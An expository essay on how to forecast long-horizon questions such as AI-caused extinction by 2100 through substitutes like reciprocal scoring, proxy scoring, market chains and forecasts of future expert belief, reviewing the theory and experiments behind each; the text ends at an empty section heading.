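# Forecasting future expert belief when the real answer comes too late

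## Questions that resolve too late, and what can stand in for the answer

Judgmental forecasting means assigning numerical probabilities to future events and later checking them against what happened. It took its modern form in tournaments, including a series that the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2010 on economics, foreign policy and elections. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, won the first two in that series, mostly with people who had no special knowledge of the subjects. Its best performers became known as superforecasters.

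The method depends on learning the answers. Some questions, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, are answered only after people have made the decisions that depend on them. When a question like this is the one a person really wants answered, it is called the ultimate question. Because nobody can wait for its answer, forecasters have looked for substitutes, most of which are forecasts of what other people believe now or will believe later.

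### Resolution and scoring

A forecasting question resolves when someone establishes the answer and the organisers can score the forecasts against it. In a talk at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, the economist Benjamin Tereick lists the benefits of resolution (*Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts*). Organisers can pay forecasters according to their accuracy and identify the accurate ones, and forecasters can learn from their mistakes.

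Organisers want a forecaster to report her credence in a claim, meaning the probability she gives it, without shading it to look bold or safe, so they use a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probabilities she holds, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower Brier score is better.

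Suppose a forecaster's credence in rain is 70%. If she reports 70%, her penalty is 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, so her expected penalty is 0.21. If she reports 90%, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.81, and her expected penalty rises to 0.25. It is also 0.25 if she reports 50%. In general, misreporting her credence raises her expected penalty by the square of the difference between the report and her true credence. Good Judgment Open uses this score, while Metaculus, another large forecasting site, uses a logarithmic one, according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

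Proper scoring rules have two weaknesses even when questions resolve promptly. First, the penalty for carelessness about rare events is tiny. A forecaster who believes an event has a 1% chance but reports 3% adds only 0.0004 to her expected Brier score. Second, a proper rule does not determine how much work a forecaster puts in. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, relayed this complaint about Metaculus, where on many questions a forecaster could gain points even if her prediction turned out as wrong as possible.

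Prediction markets reward accuracy through trade. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If it sells for 60 cents, a trader who thinks the event is 70% likely expects to gain 10 cents by buying, and her purchase pushes the price up. Under fairly mild assumptions, the price settles near the traders' average belief, so observers read it as a probability.

### What goes wrong with an outcome in 2100

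A forecaster who answers a question about 2100 today will probably never see her score. She cannot learn from it, and nobody can use it to decide whether to trust her. Delay may also change what people predict. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) cites Tetlock's earlier finding that forecasters, especially those who see the world through one big idea, make stronger, more theory-driven predictions when feedback is far off.

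Questions about human extinction pose a further problem, because forecasters can be scored only if humanity survives, in which case the correct answer is "no". A forecaster who cares about her score therefore does best to report a probability of zero, whatever she believes, so a scoring rule that is proper for questions about rain is not proper for questions about extinction. Markets have the same problem. A contract on extinction pays nothing if people survive, and nobody can collect on it if they don't, so a low price is not evidence that the risk is low.

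For outcomes that leave someone alive to collect, the obstacle is the time value of money. At 5% a year, a dollar paid in 2100 is worth about 2.7 cents in 2026. Much shorter delays matter too. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes a trader who can pay 50 cents for a contract she thinks is worth 60. She expects to make 10 cents whether it resolves tomorrow or in five years, but over five years a bond yielding 4% a year would earn her slightly more on the same 50 cents, with much less risk.

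In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) worked out how this discounting affects prices. If traders discount the payoff by a factor *b*, a dollar paid later is worth 1/*b* now. At price *p*, only people with a credence above *pb* will buy, and only people with a credence below 1 − (1 − *p*)*b* will bet against. Everyone in between stays out. With *b* at 1.2 and a price of 80 cents, a buyer needs a credence above 96%, while a seller needs one below 76%. More would-be buyers than sellers drop out, so the price moves towards 50%. Page and Clemen found this pattern in trades from 1,787 real markets that lasted more than a month. Likely events were priced too low and unlikely ones too high, and the bias grew with the time left.

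For a payoff in 2100 at 5% a year, *b* is about 37. At that value, nobody in the model trades at any price between roughly 3 and 97 cents, however sure they are. But the model assumes that traders hold their contracts to the end, and in practice they can sell them earlier.

A long-dated price is also hard to interpret as a probability. During 2025, the "no" side of a market on whether Jesus Christ would return that year traded for months at around 96 cents. Gebele and Matthes (2026) argue in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* that such a price is compatible with near certainty, since a buyer earns about 4.2% for locking up money for most of a year. Near-certain contracts tend to sell for less at longer horizons, and correcting prices for the delay removed 48–88% of this effect.

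The two largest exchanges now pay interest on open positions. Kalshi began in October 2024, and Polymarket began in September 2025 for selected markets. Maresca tested the idea in simulated markets with language models as traders. Stretching the horizon from four days to two years added a pricing error of only 0.72 percentage points, and interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. It also raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%. So the problem may be quite treatable over a few years. Interest is less useful over 74 years, because the exchange has to survive that long and traders still give up the higher return they could earn on shares. It also doesn't help with bets on human extinction, since no trader would be alive to collect.

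### The substitutes

All the substitutes exchange the distant outcome for something observable soon.

One stand-in is another group's present forecast. In reciprocal scoring, organisers pay two separate teams according to how close each comes to the other's median forecast. Karger and colleagues point out that teams can then get feedback within days on a forecast about events 25 years away. They call skill at predicting other people's forecasts a "silver standard", below the gold standard of predicting events.

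Another stand-in is an expert's future credence. A forecaster predicts what probability a named person or panel will give in, say, 2031 to the ultimate question, and that year the organisers ask the person or panel for it.

A market can also pay on its own later price. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, another instalment of the Astral Codex Ten column, sketches a chain of markets on whether America's GDP will exceed China's in 2100. The last market opens in 2095 and pays on the real answer. The one before it opens in 2090 and pays on the last market's price at the end of 2095, and so on back to the present in five-year steps. Organisers can use this design to magnify small differences. An analyst who thinks the true chance is 52% when the price is 50% has little reason to tie up money for a 4% return, but she might double her stake if she can bet on which five-point band the price will fall into five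 years from now. Paying the last market on the real answer guards against circularity, in which forecasters track one another's beliefs and lose contact with the event. Arun, in *Recursive forecasting*, proposes a similar chain for getting long-range forecasts out of AI models, and warns that without a last check against the real outcome the models could predict anything, so long as each prediction agreed with the next.

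Predictions of a rival team, an expert or a later price are all meta-forecasts, meaning forecasts of what people believe or will believe. The remaining substitute is a crux, an earlier event in the world whose outcome would change someone's credence in the ultimate question. Forecasters estimate the probability of the crux, then make two conditional forecasts of the distant outcome, one if the crux happens and one if it doesn't. The overall probability is the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the probabilities that the crux does and doesn't happen.

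Tereick's example of a near event was an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years. The distant event was AI with superhuman abilities across a broad range of cognitive tasks within fifty years. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025, so organisers could now score forecasts of the medal, but they still could not score estimates of what the medal implies for the distant event. Tereick says these conditional forecasts are still forecasts of the long-term event, and rewarding them requires another method, such as comparing them with other people's forecasts.

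### Why a future belief can stand in for an event

The case for forecasting beliefs rests on the law of iterated expectations, a result in probability theory. By this law, a person's current credence equals the average of her possible future credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

Suppose an expert gives a 20% chance to an AI catastrophe by 2100 and is waiting for the results of an important experiment. She thinks there is a 25% chance of bad results, which would raise her credence to 50%, and a 75% chance of good results, which would lower it to 10%. Her expected credence after the experiment is then 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.125 + 0.075 = 0.20. If she is coherent, this must equal her credence today. In a thousand equally likely futures, the results are bad in 250, of which 125 end in catastrophe, and good in 750, of which 75 end in catastrophe. That is 200 catastrophes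 in a thousand futures, which is the 20% chance she gives before seeing any results. If she expected her credence to average 30% next year, she would already have reason to hold 30% today.

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned this into a norm of rational belief, the principle of Reflection. Under this principle, a person's present credence in a claim should be *r* on the supposition that her later credence will be *r*. Her present credence should therefore equal her expected future credence. *Williams on Accuracy, Reflection, and Conditionalization* (2013), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, links the norm to accuracy. If the expert's credence were 60% and she knew it would later be either 50% or 10%, a credence of 50% would be closer to both possible future values, so she would have no good reason to stay at 60%.

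Critics soon found cases where following the principle would be a mistake. Many resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew that the sirens' song would disorder his mind, and van Fraassen (1995) replied to them with a more general version of the principle. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) discusses a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she is about to take it should not become 99% sure now. Briggs therefore requires Reflection only of a person who is certain that she will learn true things and respond to them properly. Others should subtract the error they expect from their future credence. Suppose a persuasive magician is about to tell you how a fair coin landed. You think there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 10% chance that he is guessing, and you know he will convince you completely. Your credence in heads, on the supposition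 that you will become certain of it, should be 95%, since half of his guesses would be right.

### What a forecast of the expert adds

So far, the equality has described a person's expectations about her own future beliefs. It also applies to an outside forecaster who knows nothing the expert doesn't and thinks she is coherent. His best estimate of her average future credence is her current credence, which anyone could learn by asking her.

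The forecast of the mean adds information if the forecaster knows something the expert has missed. Suppose he has looked into the experiment and puts the chance of bad results at 40%, where she puts it at 25%. He then expects her credence to average 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.10, or 26%, which is six points above the 20% implied by her own odds. That gap reflects his disagreement with her, and next year's survey can start to test it.

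Forecasting an expert's later opinion can also help by rewarding honest effort. The expert's own 20% may be a careless guess, since nobody will check it before 2100. A forecaster who will be paid in 2027 for predicting her opinion correctly has reason to read what she will read and consider how she will respond to it. This helps only to the extent that her later opinion is itself careful.

Organisers have to ask forecasters for the mean of the expert's possible future credences. In the example, the mean is 20%, but the median and the most likely value are both 10%. Scoring forecasts by squared error, as the Brier score does, rewards forecasters for reporting the mean. Scoring by absolute error would reward them for reporting the median, and a reader who took that 10% for the probability of catastrophe would underestimate it by half.

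The spread of an expert's possible future credences shows how much she expects to learn. An expert who will be at 19% or 21% next year and one who will be at 10% or 50% can both be at 20% today, but only the second expects to learn much. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) shows that, for a person who updates correctly, the expected movement of belief equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Movement here is the squared change in credence, and uncertainty is the credence times one minus itself. If the second expert has a 25% chance of ending at 50% and a 75% chance of ending at 10%, her expected movement is 0.25 × 0.30² + 0.75 × 0.10² = 0.03. Her uncertainty starts at 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 and falls on average to 0.13, which is also a drop of 0.03. What she learns should therefore remove, on average, a bit under a fifth of her uncertainty.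 The same idea underlies comparing cruxes by their value of information, meaning how much each is expected to teach. Real experts may move more or less than a coherent person would, which surveys can test.

### When the expert deserves deference

Forecasting an expert's later opinion helps only if that opinion is good evidence about the real answer. For example, someone who perfectly predicted what an astrologer will believe in 2031 about the year 2100 would learn nothing about 2100 itself.

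In *Deference Done Better* (2021), Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues say that you defer to an expert when you would rather base any decision on her opinions than on your own. They prove that this is the same as expecting her estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. An expert can pass this test even if she doubts her own reliability. An anti-expert fails it. If she always gives 20% to the true one of two possibilities, someone who gives each 50% does better by ignoring her.

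Deference can also be limited to a subject. In their example, people trust the weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Similarly, a machine-learning researcher might deserve deference on what the next generation of models will be able to do, but much less on whether a society could recover from a catastrophe, though a credence in extinction by 2100 depends on both. The date also matters, because the person to be trusted is the expert of 2031, who will have seen five more years of evidence. One can reasonably defer to her while disagreeing with today's expert.

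It is hard to establish whether a given expert passes the test on questions that need a substitute for the real answer, since nobody has a track record on extinction. Karger and colleagues propose being wary of measures based on other people's judgments and crediting them only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias in forecasts, or help to predict events that do resolve.

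## Two teams predicting each other: the reciprocal scoring experiments

Karger and Tetlock had already tested one such measure when they gave that advice. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies. In one, people who were recruited online forecast events less than four weeks away, so the researchers could check the forecasts against the outcomes. In the other, experienced forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 policies would save from COVID-19, a quantity nobody can observe directly.

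### How the method works

The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and split them into independent groups, usually two. They pay each forecaster more the smaller the squared distance between her answer and the other group's median. They use the median because a few extreme answers can change an average a lot.

This payment rewards a forecaster for reporting what she expects the other group's median to be. If she thinks the others will work hard and have no bias, that figure is her own best estimate of the truth. But if she puts a risk at 30% and expects the others' median to be 20%, she earns more by saying 20%. This is one reason to recruit people with good track records, since forecasters have less cause to expect bias from them.

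Karger and colleagues formalise the incentive in a model. A forecaster chooses how much effort *e* to spend, receives a noisy signal of the true value θ that becomes more precise with effort, and submits a forecast *f*. Her utility is

−α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *f̄*)² − *C*(*e*)

where *f̄* is the average of everyone's forecasts, α measures how much she cares about being right for its own sake, π is the size of the prize, and *C*(*e*) is the cost of her effort. Without the prize, organisers have no way to buy effort, because they can't observe θ and so can't pay her for getting close to it. With it, they can get more effort by raising π. There is no public information in the model, so a forecaster never has to choose between what she alone knows and what everybody knows.

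### Why careless answers can win

The main danger is that forecasters can match each other without doing any work. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with the question of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, answer without consulting each other. Each can say 0 with almost no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In this simplified example, all three win a large prize if their answers match and nothing if they don't.

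Suppose all three say 0. If Bob alone switches to 500 million, the answers no longer match and he loses the prize, so he has no reason to do the modelling. The same reasoning holds if all three say 100 million or all three say 500 million. Each of these is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The organisers want the one at 500 million, but they can't recognise it because they don't know the answer either. The forecasters have some reason to prefer the equilibria that take less work, since the prize is the same.

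Now suppose that Anna always does the modelling, and that Bob and Charlie know someone in the tournament does. Any answer except 500 million wins them nothing, so if the prize is worth the effort, they do the modelling too. The argument also assumes that everyone who works hard expects the others who work hard to reach the same answer. This is plausible for a well-defined calculation, but much less so for an estimate of the risk of human extinction.

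The argument also depends on the all-or-nothing prize, which the researchers did not use in practice. When payment depends on the distance from a median, Anna has much less influence. If she says 500 million and the other eleven members of her team say 0, her team's median is still 0, and everyone on the opposing team does best by saying 0. A forecaster paid this way has a financial reason to work only if she expects around half of the other team to work too. Karger and colleagues still expect real people to work harder under this rule than under the all-or-nothing prize.

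*Mantic Monday 11/15* points out that the method depends heavily on who takes part and what they believe about each other. If many weak forecasters enter, the strong ones will correctly predict that the others will give weak answers, and everyone will converge on those. The method therefore needs good forecasters who know that the others are good, know that the others know this, and so on. Tetlock's years of publicly identifying superforecasters may have helped to create that common knowledge.

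### Private information, laziness and collusion

A forecaster may also know something useful that the other team doesn't. Karger and colleagues imagine that she has read an untranslated article in an uncommon language. If she expects the other team to miss it, she scores best by leaving it out of her forecast. To address this, they propose using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

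That figure depends heavily on the team's size and each member's chance of finding the article. For a team of 12, the size the researchers used in their own tournament, the chance that nobody finds it is 28%. For a team of 50 whose members each have a 1% chance of finding it, the figure is about 60%. Whoever finds the article must also persuade enough teammates to move the median.

The researchers suggest discouraging laziness by choosing people who value their reputation among teammates and requiring everyone to contribute visibly to the team's discussions. Organisers can also hold a contest within each team for the best written reasoning, with outside judges. Another problem is collusion, since two friends on opposite teams could agree on a number. Ordinary tournaments hardly have this problem, because forecasters can't change the outcome of an election by agreeing on a forecast. Organisers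 can make collusion harder by keeping team membership anonymous, monitoring how forecasters reach their answers, using more than two teams, and scoring each forecaster against randomly chosen individuals on other teams.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding honest answers that nobody can check. Lehmann thinks collusion is probably harder in groups than in pairs, but warns that skilled forecasters may be better at colluding than ordinary participants.

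### A test on questions that were about to resolve

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They excluded anyone who failed comprehension or attention checks, finished too quickly or gave logically impossible answers, which left 1,284. The participants answered ten questions about 30 June, such as how many new COVID-19 cases India would confirm, what Brent crude oil would cost and how hot Central Park would get. For each quantity they gave five percentiles. The 5th percentile, for example, is the number the forecaster thinks has a 5% chance of being too high.

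The researchers randomly assigned participants to three conditions. In the Brier condition, the five people whose forecasts came closest to the actual outcomes won $100 each. In the reciprocal condition, the same prizes went to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the control condition, the researchers picked the five winners at random and told participants that nobody would check their accuracy.

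The main measure was the squared distance between a participant's 50th percentile forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The researchers standardised the scores so that the control group had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The control group's median is below 0 because a minority of very bad forecasters raised its average.

| Group | Median error, 50th percentile only | Median error, all five percentiles | Median time on survey |
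|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

On the main measure, the difference between reciprocal and Brier scoring could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40), while reciprocal scoring clearly beat the control condition (p = 0.001). The two incentivised groups also spent similar amounts of time and consulted similar numbers of sources. Reciprocal scoring looks slightly worse when the groups are compared by averages instead of medians. On average, Brier scoring improved on the control group by 0.18 and reciprocal scoring by 0.12.

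Reciprocal scoring did worse than Brier scoring on the measure that used all five percentiles (p = 0.03), but this measure can favor ranges that are too narrow. It adds up the squared distances of the five numbers from the outcome, so a lower total is better. In the researchers' example, a forecaster gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees, the temperature turns out to be 75, and her total is 1,125. If she had given 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82, her total would have been only 135, even though the outcome would have fallen outside her 90% range.

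So the measure favours narrow ranges. The reciprocal group's typical range was wider than the Brier group's on eight of the ten questions and the same on the other two. Part of the reciprocal group's deficit may therefore come from admitting more uncertainty, which is not a fault.

A more serious limitation is that the two groups did not predict each other. The participants predicted the superforecasters, but the superforecasters predicted only the outcomes, and the researchers promised them prizes for accuracy. The participants' target was therefore fixed and firmly tied to the real answer, so the lazy equilibria could not arise. Lehmann similarly argues that people who believe superforecasters are much closer to the truth than they are have a stronger reason to report honestly than people who must predict a group no better than themselves.

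The instructions also encouraged accuracy. They told the reciprocal group that superforecasters are very accurate, so the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. Lehmann finds from other experiments that assuring people that honesty is in their interest improves their answers, even when nobody explains how the scoring works.

Participants also seem to have had little idea how the panel would differ from them. The superforecasters' median forecast for new cases in India was about 75,000. The reciprocal group's was about 122,000, no closer than the Brier group's 118,000 or the control group's 117,000. Most people in the reciprocal group were probably just giving their own best estimate. They tried about as hard as people paid for being right, which is encouraging for the method, but their questions would resolve within weeks and they had a trusted panel to predict.

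In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues describe the objective and reciprocal measures as highly correlated, at least in the short run. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because it compared the accuracy of groups working under different incentives. Two groups can be equally accurate even if the individuals who best match a panel are not the best at predicting events.

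### Thirteen policies against COVID-19

The second study came closer to the design the researchers had proposed. In August 2020 they recruited two teams of a dozen forecasters, all with excellent records in earlier tournaments. The forecasters estimated total US COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and in 2021, then estimated them again assuming a particular policy took effect. There were eleven single policies and two bundles. The difference between the two estimates was the policy's expected effect. In the questions, each policy took effect immediately, so that forecasters would not treat its adoption as a sign that the pandemic had got worse.

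The tournament lasted two weeks. Forecasters worked alone for the first four days, then could use message boards and see their own team's median. Each forecaster's bonus depended on the average squared difference between their forecasts and the other team's medians.

The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order. The rank correlation between their median estimates for 2020 was 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation was lower for their 25th percentile estimates (0.60) and 75th percentile estimates (0.74).

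A bundle of a federal mask mandate, free masks for everyone and a three-week stay-at-home order ranked first, and the forecasters expected it to prevent 48,000 deaths in 2020. The stay-at-home order alone came next at 27,500, followed by a ban on gatherings of more than ten people (22,250) and the mask mandate (20,750). Federal contact tracing (8,500) and a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people (7,500) were near the bottom. A $20 billion vaccine prize ranked last, and they expected it to prevent no deaths by the end of the year. The forecasters' separate estimates for the three policies in the top bundle add up to 64,750 deaths prevented, which is 16,750 more than they expected from the bundle.

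Nineteen participants completed an anonymous survey afterwards. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and they put the average difference at about 15%. Asked about reasons, four people said they had thought the other team might be biased in a certain direction, three thought they had information the other team lacked, and five thought they could spot patterns in how forecasters would respond.

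The most common reason, which seven people gave, was that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. That median was available on the platform, so forecasters could copy it without doing any research. The remedies are therefore in tension, because free discussion within a team spreads private information but also gives a lazy forecaster a good guess at what the other team will say.

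### Why agreement between the teams is not accuracy

Two teams can agree because both are right or because both are making the same mistake. Suppose the true value is θ, Team A's median is θ + *s* + *a*, and Team B's is θ + *s* + *b*, where *s* is an error they share and *a* and *b* are their separate errors. The difference between the medians is *a* − *b*, so *s* doesn't affect the difference or the payments based on it, however large *s* is. Averaging the two medians doesn't remove *s*.

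Shared errors were likely in this tournament, because both teams could draw on the same epidemiological models, clinical papers and news reports. A rank correlation is a particularly weak check for such errors, since it would still have been 0.83 if both teams had overstated the effect of every policy threefold.

The forecasts of total deaths are more informative, because those questions did resolve. For 2020, the median forecast was 280,000 and the reported toll was about 379,000, which was above the forecasters' 75th percentile (333,000) but below their 95th (450,000). For 2021, the median forecast was about 110,000. By 29 September, the toll had reached almost 317,000, already above their 95th percentile of 300,000.

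This does not show that reciprocal scoring made the forecasts worse, since there was no comparison group paid for accuracy. The forecasters were also working in August 2020, before anyone knew when vaccines would arrive or which variants would spread, and other projections for 2020 were still similar in late September. But the teams' close agreement gave no indication that their forecasts for 2020 were off by about 99,000 deaths, twice the effect they attributed to the best bundle.

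The effects of the policies are harder to check. Karger and colleagues compare the forecasters' ranking with several retrospective studies. Sharma and colleagues (2021) studied 114 areas of Europe and found that restrictions on gatherings of more than 30 people were among the least effective measures. They also found evidence that strict mask rules did more than closing schools and universities. Both findings fit the forecasters' ranking. The weak evidence for contact tracing in studies by Liu and colleagues and by Leffler and colleagues also fits it.

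The forecasters' ranking fits later studies less well for the stay-at-home order. They ranked it first among the single policies, but several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders did more than other measures. Karger and colleagues reply that their version was stricter than most American orders, because it kept everyone except essential workers at home for three weeks, apart from essential trips. *Mantic Monday 11/15* found the same discrepancy between the ranking and a study by Brauner and colleagues, and offered another explanation. The study may have measured what an order adds to closures already in place, while the forecasters were estimating its total effect.

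Even a perfect match would have been weak evidence because, as the same column points out, a forecaster could have found the best existing study and repeated its results. Karger and colleagues deliberately chose policies that other researchers were already examining, so some of the agreement may come from shared sources. For a question about 2100, there may be no good study for both teams to find.

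### Similar schemes before and since

Researchers had field-tested paying people to guess each other's guesses before 2021. In *Two Information Aggregation Mechanisms for Predicting the Opening Weekend Box Office Revenues of Films*, Court, Gillen and colleagues (2018) asked people to predict the takings of new films in Australia. In the "Guess of Guesses" version, participants earned more for being close to the median guess. This method predicted the actual figures well, though a pool in which people bet on the revenue itself did better.

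This is encouraging but limited evidence. The study had 167 participants and no control group. Lehmann adds that the questions in the two versions may have differed in difficulty, and that it isn't clear how well participants understood that their reward depended on the median.

Proxy scoring is closely related to reciprocal scoring. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski and colleagues, 2017) proposes scoring a forecast immediately against a stand-in for the outcome, such as the average of everyone's forecasts. If a forecaster expects that average to be a better estimate than her own, and to be right on average given what she knows, she does best to report her true credence. If she knows something the crowd doesn't, she has the same reason to withhold it as under reciprocal scoring.

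In one of two later tests of proxy scoring that Lehmann describes, Atanasov and colleagues (2025) used it on low-probability events. The forecasts were significantly more accurate than those people made without any incentive, and about as accurate as those made under Brier scoring. This matters for long-range work because many of the catastrophes people want to forecast are thought to be unlikely.

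In 2023 Atanasov and colleagues had asked instead whether proxy scores can identify the people who later prove accurate. They tested the scores on data from two past forecasting tournaments. The scores barely predicted who would do well in one tournament but predicted it extremely well in the other, where for much of the tournament they were a better guide than the forecasters' records up to that point. Lehmann notes that the paper doesn't explain the difference, which makes it hard to know which result to expect elsewhere.

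Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) provide some direct evidence about how incentives affect effort. They asked people to guess which of two boxes of marbles the experimenters had selected. Before guessing, participants could draw marbles from the selected box, but they had to do an extra unpaid task for each draw. People paid for being right did the most tasks, followed by people whose pay depended on other participants' answers, and then people with no incentive. Those who did more tasks also guessed more accurately.

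Lehmann's review, as revised in May 2025, lists no replication of either 2021 study. The most discouraging result it covers is from Gao and colleagues (2014), who tested a simple game in which each player received a private signal, reported it and earned money based on how the report compared with another player's. Over repeated rounds, players learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more than the truth. A group paid a flat fee reported more honestly.

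The scoring in this game was easy to exploit because players had only two possible reports and could see what each combination would pay. The game also favoured the flat fee because honesty took no effort, whereas an honest forecast of a hard question can take days of research. Even so, these players had the true answer in front of them and reported a false one because agreeing on it paid better.

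## How forecasts of belief can part from the truth

The players in Gao and colleagues' game chose to report something false. But a forecast of belief can also stop tracking the event even when every forecaster works hard, reasons well and doesn't want to game the scoring.

### Keynes's beauty contest

John Maynard Keynes described the underlying problem in his *General Theory* of 1936. He compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average preference. A reader who wants to win ignores her own taste and tries to guess what the others will pick, knowing that they are doing the same.

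Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, modeled the contest mathematically. Each person names a number and wants it to be close to both the true value and the numbers other people name. The weight on matching others is *r*, between 0 and 1. Everyone sees the same public signal, such as a well-known report, and each person also has a private signal from her own research. Both signals are right on average but contain some error. A signal's precision, one divided by the variance of its error, is *a* for the public signal and *b* for the private one.

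Someone who cares only about the truth weights the two signals by their precision, so her own research gets a weight of *b*/(*a* + *b*). Once matching matters, the weight on her own research falls to

*b*(1 − *r*) / (*a* + *b*(1 − *r*))

and the public signal gets the rest. If the two signals are equally precise (*a* = *b* = 1), her own research has a weight of 0.50 when *r* is 0, 0.33 when *r* is 0.5, and only 0.09 when *r* is 0.9.

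Suppose a group of forecasters have all read a report with an estimate that a certain pandemic would kill 20 million people, and one forecaster's own equally reliable research points to 40 million. Her best estimate is 30 million. She expects the other forecasters' own research to average 30 million, since that is her best guess at the truth, so she expects their estimates to average 25 million. By the same reasoning, she thinks they will expect an average of 22.5 million, and each further round of guessing halves the remaining distance to the report's estimate. Even if everyone is rational, she ends up answering 26.7 million if *r* is 0.5 and 21.8 million if *r* is 0.9.

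Averaging many forecasts tends to cancel out the errors in people's private research, but not the error in the report, because everyone has read it. If the report is 10 million too low, the average of a very large group will be 5 million too low when *r* is 0 and 9.1 million too low when *r* is 0.9. An organiser who wants an accurate average would like people to rely more on their private research. Morris and Shin show that with *n* people the ideal weight on private research is *nb*/(*a* + *nb*), which is 92% for 12 people with equally precise signals. They also note that people have less reason to pay for research that will hardly affect their answers.

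This weakens the case for forecasting beliefs. The law of iterated expectations holds for one person's credences, but *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (Allen, Morris and Shin, 2006) shows that it generally fails for the average belief of people with different information. Suppose the true figure in the example is 40 million, so people's research averages 40 million. Their average estimate is then 30 million, but their average estimate of that average is 25 million.

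The gap grows with each link in a chain of people predicting what the next group will predict. If signals are equally precise and nobody learns along the way, the truth has a weight of only 1/32 after five links. In a fuller model, Allen and colleagues let traders learn from past prices. Public information still influences prices too much, and prices respond slowly to changes in the asset's real value, even though the asset pays that value at the end. Paying the last market in a chain on the real outcome, as the proposal for long-range GDP markets does, is therefore not enough to remove the bias.

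People seem to be less strategic than the model assumes. *Measuring agents' reaction to private and public information in games* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2013) reports a laboratory test of a similar game. Participants gave the public signal more weight than the private one, and its weight rose as matching others became more important. But they gave it less weight than the theory predicts, because they underestimated how much it revealed about other people's beliefs. This fits the 2021 reciprocal scoring experiment, in which most participants apparently gave their own best estimates. Experienced forecasters may behave more as the theory predicts, since some of those in the COVID-19 tournament admitted to moving their answers away from their own best estimates.

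### Reciprocal scoring and shared information

The model that Karger and colleagues use to justify reciprocal scoring has almost the same structure. In it, a forecaster puts weight α/(α + π) on her estimate of the truth and π/(α + π) on her estimate of the average forecast, where α measures how much she cares about being right and π is the prize. The second weight corresponds to *r*. But in their model she reports exactly what her own research suggests, however large the prize is.

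This result depends on an assumption in a footnote that the forecaster considers every possible value equally likely before doing any research. She and the others have no shared starting point and no shared report, so the public precision *a* is 0. The weight on her own research is then *b*(1 − *r*)/[*b*(1 − *r*)], which is 1 for any *r* below 1. Her own signal is her best guess both at the truth and at what the others have found.

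Real forecasters share a lot of information, including news stories, historical base rates and one another's earlier forecasts. Once the model includes this shared information, a large prize gives a forecaster a reason to do more research but also to leave most of it out of her answer. For example, if π is nine times α, then *r* is 0.9, and a forecaster whose research is as precise as the public information gives her own findings a weight of 9%. Karger and colleagues cite a similar earlier result by Waggoner and Chen (2014), who showed that paying two people to agree brings out what is common knowledge between them.

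Karger and colleagues' main remedy for private information is large teams that share what they find, and it helps here. Suppose 12 teammates each do independent research as precise as the public report and share all of it. Their pooled information is then 12 times as precise as the report. If both teams do this, the weight on the pooled information at an *r* of 0.9 is 55%, and with teams of 50 it is 83%. The real gain is probably smaller, because teammates tend to read the same sources and so make some of the same errors.

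Organisers can also recruit forecasters who care about the truth for its own sake, which lowers *r*. With 12 people on each team, lowering *r* from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the weight on the pooled research from 55% to 86%.

Forecasts of future experts have an advantage here over forecasts of a rival team, because what one person knows today may be widely known by the survey date. The forecaster whose best estimate is 30 million deaths expects an average estimate of 25 million from people who know only as much as she does. But if she is predicting the experts of 2031, who will each have private evidence nine times as precise as the report, she should predict 29 million, because they will give the report a weight of only 10%. The more the experts are likely to learn, the closer her forecast of them comes to her own best estimate.

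### When the experts share a mistake

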